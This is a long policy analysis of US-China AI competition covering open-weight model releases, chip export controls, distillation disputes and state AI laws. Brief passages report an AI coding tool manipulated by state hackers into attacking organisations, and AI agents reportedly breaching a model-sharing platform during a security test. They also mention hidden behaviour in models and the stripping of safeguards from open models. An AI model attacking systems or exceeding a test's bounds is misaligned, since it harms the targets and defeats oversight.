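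Zuckerberg's argument depends heavily on how easily models can be stolen. Spies may fail to steal a closed model, but publishing one guarantees that China has it. His case is much stronger if laboratories cannot keep secrets for more than a few months, as their security staff have often feared. Meta also had a commercial reason to give models away, because it earns its money from advertising and free models hurt competitors that charge for theirs.

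The argument gained a Chinese example in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model under a license that let anyone use it commercially. A week later, DeepSeek's phone app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people should instead conclude that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, not that China was overtaking America. Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

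Much of the political reaction mixed up DeepSeek's app with its weights. The app sends users' conversations to servers in China, which was a good reason for Texas to bar it from state employees' devices that month. A copy of R1 on an American server sends nothing to China, and Microsoft was offering one to its cloud customers within days.

During the trade disputes of 2025, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, written with a lecturer at Oxford. The article argues that Washington should support American open models because many governments and companies abroad want AI that they can afford and control. According to the article, Chinese companies offer it free, with models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, while American companies offer too little that is comparable. Foreign users will therefore accept Chinese models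 even when they know the risks, it argues, and China will build the foundations of their digital economies. The article gives no figures for how many countries were turning to China, so its claim is a plausible prediction more than a documented trend.

The Trump administration adopted this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. It argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research, and it called for "leading open models founded on American values". The plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its models and proposes to help mainly by giving startups and researchers better access to computing. The administration also wanted the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions.

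A week later, Meta, the company most identified with openness, began to retreat from it. Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune reported (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI moved the other way and on August 5 released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman hoped the world would build on a free American AI stack that reflected democratic values. Because OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, its researchers first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

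These releases did not close the gap. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about twenty American laboratories releasing good models in November 2025, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licenses, so they had far less influence. The campaign's founder, Nathan Lambert, worked at one of those laboratories, the nonprofit Ai2.

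### Restriction as a way to win

The case for restriction began with the fear that China would use American models against the United States. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, intending to use it for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's license forbade military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Days later it opened Llama to American defense agencies and contractors.

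ChatBIT shows that a license will not keep a published model away from a foreign army. It is weaker evidence of military harm, because the model was small, the researchers did not report that anyone had put it into service, and Alibaba was already publishing strong models that Chinese officers could use instead of Meta's.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader measure on January 29, 2025, two days after DeepSeek set off a fall in stock prices. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China, research with Chinese institutions and American investment in Chinese AI. Hawley argued that China would use American money and data against the United States. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison, and critics warned that the penalties might apply to Americans who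 downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model. The export ban could also have applied to American open models, since people in China can download weights posted on the internet. The bill has not become law.

In a report that April, the House Select Committee on China found it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models by unlawful distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to HSToday, a homeland security trade publication. The committee recommended tighter export controls and action on the risks from Chinese models. By then, the proposals focused more on Chinese weights entering the United States than on American weights reaching China.

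### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3. It nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights. Chip stocks fell, and the administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and could sanction their makers.

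Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, defended the Chinese models that same day in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He called them "excellent" and said American companies should use them. In response to the fear that they contain a back door to Beijing, he said a company can customize a downloaded model and run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that controls what the model can reach. A sandbox can stop a model from sending files to China, but it protects less well against hidden behavior, because programmers use the code a model writes outside the sandbox. Huang also thought cheap models would bring AI to more people and so raise demand for computing, which is in Nvidia's interest: "Free AI should be great for chips." He rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint" because both countries would go on using AI forever.

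Three days later, Huang promoted the open letter. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend. The letter said that America would win by "diffusing" AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that companies need open weights to do this cheaply without depending on one supplier. Despite its title, the letter never mentions China, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed it. One OpenAI executive had just warned of a "dystopian hellscape" in which Chinese open models dominated, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI could still sign because the letter also defends American open models, including its own.

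Harry Godfrey, who directs a lobby group for nearly 200 startups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere (ChinaTechNews.com, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business of selling access to closed models. On July 27 Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position and denied ever having supported a ban. He wrote that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and described two fears.

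One danger is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Publishing model weights is irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and hands to the army. Another danger is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model, or that the model itself will behave dangerously. Publishing the weights makes this worse, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them afterward. But banning American businesses from using such models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

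Amodei therefore asked for three other things: no sales of powerful chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He added that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them. Even if the same tests applied to every model, they could restrict open models more, because the maker of a closed model that does badly can add monitoring and release it anyway, while a company that publishes weights cannot.

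Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about attack and defense. The signatories wrote that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outsiders will find flaws faster than one company can. They cited open-source software, which runs most of the internet, as a precedent. Amodei replied that biology may work the other way, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when everything goes well. Both could be right about their own examples, since a software fix protects every user who installs it, but immunizing people takes much longer. The software analogy also has a problem, because a programmer can read source code and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's billions of weights. In a 2025 dispute over the same issue, Amodei called the debate over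 open source a "red herring" because language models are fundamentally opaque (Fortune, 2025).

Meta returned to openness on August 10, when it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models, and announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In Meta's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, arguing that they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in a few companies. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world instead, and asked Washington to loosen the rules on training data and protect distillation. Nolan (2026) noted in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta itself had used distillation to train Glimmer from its larger model.

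The 2026 essay's case for publishing weights fits poorly with its argument about the race. Zuckerberg wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" and warned that delaying an American release by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. But a company that publishes its best weights gives up that advantage on the day of release, because everyone, including Chinese laboratories, can use them. Zuckerberg might answer that wide use matters more than a short technical lead, but then a month's delay would matter less too.

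### Cheap models in the hands of attackers

That autumn, supporters of restricting open models got their best evidence, which concerned hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. According to the House committees, the developer judged it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, the government's standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

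In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Citing public reports, the committees wrote that the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

These events support parts of several positions. Huang had argued in July that holding back Mythos achieved little, because "open models are available anyhow". By September that was largely true of hacking, though five months is long enough for defenders with early access to fix many weaknesses. Amodei's doubts about a ban also hold up, since no American law about what businesses may use would have stopped the attacker in South Korea. Zuckerberg pointed to defenders, such as those who used open models to handle the summer's break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR documented in August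 that OpenAI's agents had carried out that attack during a security test, so keeping weights private had not prevented it.

Congress focused on keeping Chinese models out of government. On October 1 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. It would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI from "foreign entities of concern", including American software that relies on such a model. A section of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and six other Chinese companies, along with any model substantially derived from theirs. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, expected a chilling effect on companies that sell to the government. Neither measure had become law by mid-October, and the United States had no general ban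 on Chinese models.

Another bill, which Congress advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Nvidia is also promoting American open models. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open model, Beam, in October. Open models from any country tend to run on Nvidia's chips.

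### Four conclusions from one Chinese lead

Almost nobody in this dispute denies that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the category as "currently dominated by China", and the House committees found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Airbnb's use of Qwen illustrates how four parties each draw a different policy conclusion from this lead.

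IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported from the committees' findings that Airbnb runs modified copies of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes around 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Airbnb told investigators that it had not paid any Chinese model developer.

The chairmen of the two committees, both Republicans, see Airbnb as a company in the early stages of dependence. They compare its situation to that of small American carriers that bought telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but the carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended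 combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's recommendations include an American open-weight program, a standard for tracing where models come from, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

The Huawei comparison holds only in part, because neither Chinese developers nor Beijing can recall a published model. A telephone network needs its supplier for parts and updates, but Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba closed. Beijing and its companies can still withhold later models or change the terms, and the chairmen report that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The food delivery company DoorDash told them that replacing one Chinese model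 inside a larger system might take six months. That is a real burden, but a far smaller one than rebuilding a telephone network. Hidden behavior in the models is a better reason for caution than dependence on the supplier, since the committees warned that ordinary tests may not detect it.

Huang sees Airbnb's choice as a success because an American company gets good AI for little money and needs computers to run it. That makes sense if winning means using AI widely, whoever made the model. Zuckerberg sees the same choice as evidence that Washington has handicapped American open models with rules that Chinese laboratories escape. Those rules may matter, but the companies with the strongest American models also have a reason not to give them away, since they make money by selling access. Meta itself stopped publishing some of its models for a while, citing safety, though no change in the law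 required it.

Amodei thinks Airbnb's choice of model barely matters to the race, because what counts is who builds the most powerful AI and what armies and police do with it. His position depends on the best American models staying ahead of the best Chinese ones. He expected that lead to be a few months at most if distillation continued, and the committees concluded that the assumption of a six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

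Huang, Zuckerberg and the chairmen all want stronger American open models, whatever they think of Airbnb using Qwen. Such models would give Airbnb an American alternative, but they would not protect the next South Korean bank from hackers. An attacker could download an American model as good at hacking as Zhipu's and strip out its safeguards just as cheaply.

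## Chip exports: selling to China or cutting it off

Training a leading AI model, or serving one to millions of people, takes hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted which ones China may buy. Nvidia wants looser limits and Anthropic wants tighter ones, and each argues that the other's policy would help China catch up.

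### How chips limit AI and how the controls work

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. AI chips suit this work because they do huge numbers of calculations at once and have fast memory close by to supply the data. People in the industry call the total computing power available to a company or country its "compute". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most of the gains in AI ability over the past decade to using more compute. Companies also need compute to test new ideas and answer customers' questions, so one that is short of chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or turn customers away.

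Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds those machines. Washington can therefore restrict China at several points. The Commerce Department can refuse a license to export a chip, and it can stop Chinese factories from buying the machines to make their own. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a license.

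These rules apply to goods that cross a border, so they do not stop a Chinese company from renting, over the internet, Nvidia chips that stay in a Malaysian data center.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200 decision

David Feith gave one of the fullest accounts of how the policy changed when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the policy tightened. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) traces the most successful control to 2019, when the first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China.

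The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 went much further, requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China and restricting many kinds of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then made the H20 for Chinese customers. The chip has modest processing power, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models on a large scale.

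In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration made these restrictions part of a much larger regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule. It let close allies buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, partly to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May. Feith thinks the administration had some good reasons, but it did not formally replace the rule, and this seems to have opened a gap. Companies in China still could not buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers containing them. The Commerce Department did not state that such sales need a license until May 31, 2026.

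The administration also blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In October Trump discussed chip purchases with Chinese leader Xi Jinping at a summit in South Korea. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule, officials review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, but Feith describes it as far beyond anything China can make at scale.

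By April 2026, the decision had not led to any H200s arriving in China. Feith suspects that Beijing's resistance is as much the reason as American licensing. Some Chinese officials may have wanted to force their laboratories to use chips from Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells.

Trade bargaining explains some of these changes better than any theory of the AI race. In 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company on the list, but the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

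### The argument for cutting China off

Dario Amodei argued for denying China chips in an essay in late January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had convinced many people that export controls had failed. He wrote that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on building smarter models. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and their lead might grow because the AI would help build better AI.

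Chinese spies might steal the finished model, which would weaken this argument. But China would still be limited by its chip supply, because running a stolen model on a large scale would take a great many chips.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former Biden official, argued to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that policy should concentrate on chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) describes the United States as ahead in chips but behind in several other things that AI needs. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what America added, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. American policy cannot easily change either fact. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes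 the gap. He faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly and urged the Trump administration not to allow sales of the H200 to China, but Trump allowed them within days.

In its 2026 paper, Anthropic thinks America could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government stops chip smuggling and keeps Chinese laboratories from using foreign data centers or copying American models. It expects AI to be transforming whole industries by then. If the government does nothing or loosens the controls, Anthropic expects Chinese laboratories to be level or only a few months behind. It also expects a lead in compute to compound, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and their models will increasingly help to design the next ones.

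The company also argues that a close race is bad for safety because labs would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei later argued that the same lead meant America could slow down safely.

Chhabra also told the senators about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code tool into attacking about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attacks are good evidence that advanced AI is already a weapon, but weak evidence for chip controls, because the hackers used an American model running on American computers. They do support Chhabra's separate request that the government restrict Chinese companies' access to American models.

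Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls. The controls keep its Chinese competitors short of chips, and its investors Google and Amazon make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. But Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese companies.

### The argument for selling

David Sacks's definition of winning, that the world should run on the American technology stack, leads to a very different chip policy. In July 2025, before Huang's trip to China, an Nvidia spokesperson said that "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard", Export Compliance Daily reported in *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). The spokesperson explained that China has one of the world's largest populations of software developers, who build open models used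 worldwide, and that Nvidia wanted all those models to run best on American technology.

The argument that chip controls could push developers toward Huawei is stronger than the usual complaint about lost sales. Developers tune their software to the chips they have, and Nvidia's customers stay with it partly because they have years of code written for its chips. If Chinese companies build their open-weight models on Huawei chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia that downloads one will have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too. America could then lose much more than the Chinese market because of the controls.

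Supporters of chip sales also argue that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, they say, the customer buys from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience. Before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, Huang said that limiting the performance of chips for China would push buyers away without hindering Beijing's progress, according to TBS News' *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. That summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said America should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Chhabra answered that the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

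Huang also told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race," then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind America," according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls. Both statements help Nvidia's case, because controls look pointless against a rival that has already caught up.

Supporters of controls reply that selling chips to China could harm American technology abroad. Feith points out that Chinese companies with better chips could build stronger models and cloud services and sell them in the countries Sacks wants to win. Anthropic similarly argues that if American chips supply China's home market, Huawei can export its own. This objection is strong because it accepts Sacks's goal. But it works better against sales of the best chips than against sales of mediocre ones, which would help Chinese companies less and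 still keep developers writing code for Nvidia.

Nvidia profits from every sale. Republican Senator John Kennedy said he did not blame Huang for wanting more money, but that anyone looking for objective advice about selling to China should look elsewhere, Brown reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. Sacks had technology investments, and the government has also had a financial interest since December 2025, because it takes a quarter of the proceeds from any H200 it lets Nvidia sell.

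### How the expected date of AGI changes the answer

The two sides disagree about when the race will be decided as well as about what winning means. Suppose that tight controls would widen America's lead by a year now, but would also give Huawei the customers it needs to become a serious global competitor by the mid-2030s. Someone who expects AGI around 2028 should support the controls, because the contest would be largely over before Huawei caught up. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, or never, should probably oppose them, even if the two people agree on every fact about chips.

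Sacks argued in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong, and Huang sees no endpoint to the race. Anthropic's 2026 paper also describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. But it treats the next two years as when America can lock in its lead, and this depends on AI speeding up its own development.

People can support chip export controls without expecting AGI. Feith barely relies on AGI and argues mainly from precision warfare and surveillance. Feith thinks AI lets a state track and target individuals in ways that last century's tyrants could not, and that the United States should not supply the computers for it. This moral and military objection to helping a hostile government would apply even without an AI race.

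### Huawei, smugglers and copied models

Estimates of the gap in compute all put the United States ahead, though they measure different things. Feith cites figures showing that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Feith also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Anthropic uses a comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, in which Huawei's total computing output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

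These numbers weaken Nvidia's argument. A company that makes a few percent of what Nvidia makes cannot soon supply China, let alone the rest of the world. But its output can grow while falling as a share of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is expanding so quickly. The 2027 figures are also based on product plans, which companies often fail to meet.

Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. Feith and Anthropic both note that Beijing was paying for a domestic chip industry years before 2022, and Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. So freer sales would probably not have persuaded Beijing to give up on its own chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. But China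 eventually succeeded in the industries Feith lists, so his examples could also suggest that it will succeed in chips.

Chipmaking equipment may matter more here than chips. The risk that chip controls will strengthen Huawei depends on whether Chinese factories can fill the orders Nvidia loses. Without EUV machines, they struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers, but China still buys a lot of older equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Blocking chip sales while leaving the equipment trade open comes closest to producing the stronger Huawei that Nvidia warns about.

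Smuggling makes China's computing power harder to estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also legally rent restricted chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

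Feith sees the smuggling as a sign that the controls are "biting", since nobody smuggles what they can easily make at home. That is reasonable, but supporters of controls tend to explain every outcome in their favor. They take Chinese laboratories' complaints of shortages as evidence that the controls are working, and blame loopholes when those laboratories release excellent models. Both explanations may be true, but Anthropic's forecast is more useful because events could prove it wrong. If Washington closed the loopholes and Chinese models still stayed only a few months behind, the argument for denying China chips would be much weaker.

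Anthropic gives distillation as the other reason Chinese laboratories have kept up. It accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, which gives them some of those models' ability at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and the White House published a memo on it in April 2026. Feith complained in June that the administration had done no more than name and shame. One bill in the Senate package that Feith supports would provide for identifying foreign companies that extract features of closed American models, and for sharing information about the threat with the models' owners.

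The companies making these accusations compete with the labs they accuse, and they have not published an agreed figure for how much Chinese models have benefited from copying. Some evidence comes from a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance, cited by Anthropic, who said that labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own supply of training data. The law is less clear than the companies' language suggests. Anthropic calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage" but also asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal.

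If a laboratory with few chips can stay close to the frontier by copying stronger models through distillation, withholding chips does less to keep its models behind. Anthropic replies that copying a model well takes a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too. Even if the copying continued, a chip shortage would limit how many people, companies and army units could use the copied models.

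### Huang's testimony and the bills in Congress

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, ten days after returning as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned in November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. In the opening statement, Huang said "America must win the global AI competition" and admitted to not having seen "Nvidia's place in geopolitics" clearly enough until recently, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

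Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, rejected the goal that Nvidia and Sacks set for the race. "The race is not simply about market share," he said in his opening remarks (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott predicted "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and wanted to stop advanced chips from going to China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed about the chips but also called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI at home. She therefore sides on chips with Republicans who want American AI to advance faster.

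Nvidia had long maintained that smugglers were not getting its best chips into China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, then told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a long supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centers and cloud companies. Nvidia stopped selling to one customer, Megaspeed, in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look inside some of its boxes. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating.

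Warren also challenged what Nvidia had told the government in license applications about the risk of the Chinese military using its chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang defended the company's view that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Beijing's wish for self-reliance makes that view plausible, but the view is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nvidia's case, which assumes that Chinese developers will come to depend on American technology if Washington lets them buy it.

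Senators also asked about money, and Huang confirmed a $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, made a couple of months before the H200 decision. Trump also owns millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. The timing of the donation looks bad, but it does not prove that the donation bought the decision, which also followed the summit with Xi and matched what Sacks had advocated for months.

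The admission damaged Nvidia's credibility on smuggling. It did not settle whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, which the senators' questions mostly left alone.

On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bills are in Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

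- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

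In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip bill from the defense package. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against that bill, and asked how he could now support it. Nvidia has less to lose than before, because it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It has stopped selling the H200s it worked hard to get permission to sell, though it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

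Congress had not voted on the final defense package by December 5. The bills would leave H200 sales legal with a license, subject to the new power to block them. The 18-month ban on Blackwells would last until mid-2028, about when Anthropic expects the lead in AI to matter most. By then Nvidia will have newer chips whose export could also be debated.

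## State AI laws: the campaigns to block them and to defend them

Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so the states write most of the rules that AI companies face at home. Since 2024, technology companies and their allies have used the AI race to argue against those rules. They argue that American companies will lose time and money complying with a patchwork of fifty different state laws, and that China will take the lead as a result. They want preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject.

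The argument for blocking state AI laws has some force. A language model is the same product in every state, and a company that serves the whole country usually has to satisfy the strictest state's law. California legislators can therefore set policy for Texans, who cannot vote for them. Google can afford lawyers in every state, but a ten-person startup cannot. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, more than anyone running a small company could have followed.

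State laws can raise companies' costs without ending the country's lead in AI, and people who argue that these laws threaten the lead seldom try to measure the effect. Most of the thousand state AI bills never became law. Data protection also provides a precedent. In 2002 California passed the country's first law requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, and every other state later wrote its own version. Companies have complained about the differences ever since, but American companies came to dominate the internet over the same period. China regulates AI too, and since 2023 has required public chatbots to pass a government security review. A law limiting which models a company may train could cost far more than a law about stolen data, so the argument has to be judged bill by bill.

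### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, assess their models' risks, undergo yearly audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have sued a company whose violations caused serious harm.

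Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Transformer quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill, writing to Wiener that federal policy would serve American leadership better than a patchwork of state laws. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million and that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

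The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who feared a catastrophe whichever country caused it. But some supporters made a national security argument. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, backed the bill because it would make companies protect their models from theft by America's adversaries. After winning changes to the text, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

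California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill would impose strict standards on large models even for the most basic tasks, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned a "race to regulate" AI, but not a race with China.

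Newsom also disagreed with people who thought California should leave the national security risks of AI to Washington, a view that is a large part of the patchwork argument. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks. The economic worry in his veto message was about California, which is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The China argument is not among the reasons he published, though it may have mattered in private.

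### The ten-year moratorium

The next attempt to stop state laws came in Congress in May 2025, when House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision included no federal safety rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had, because it violated states' rights.

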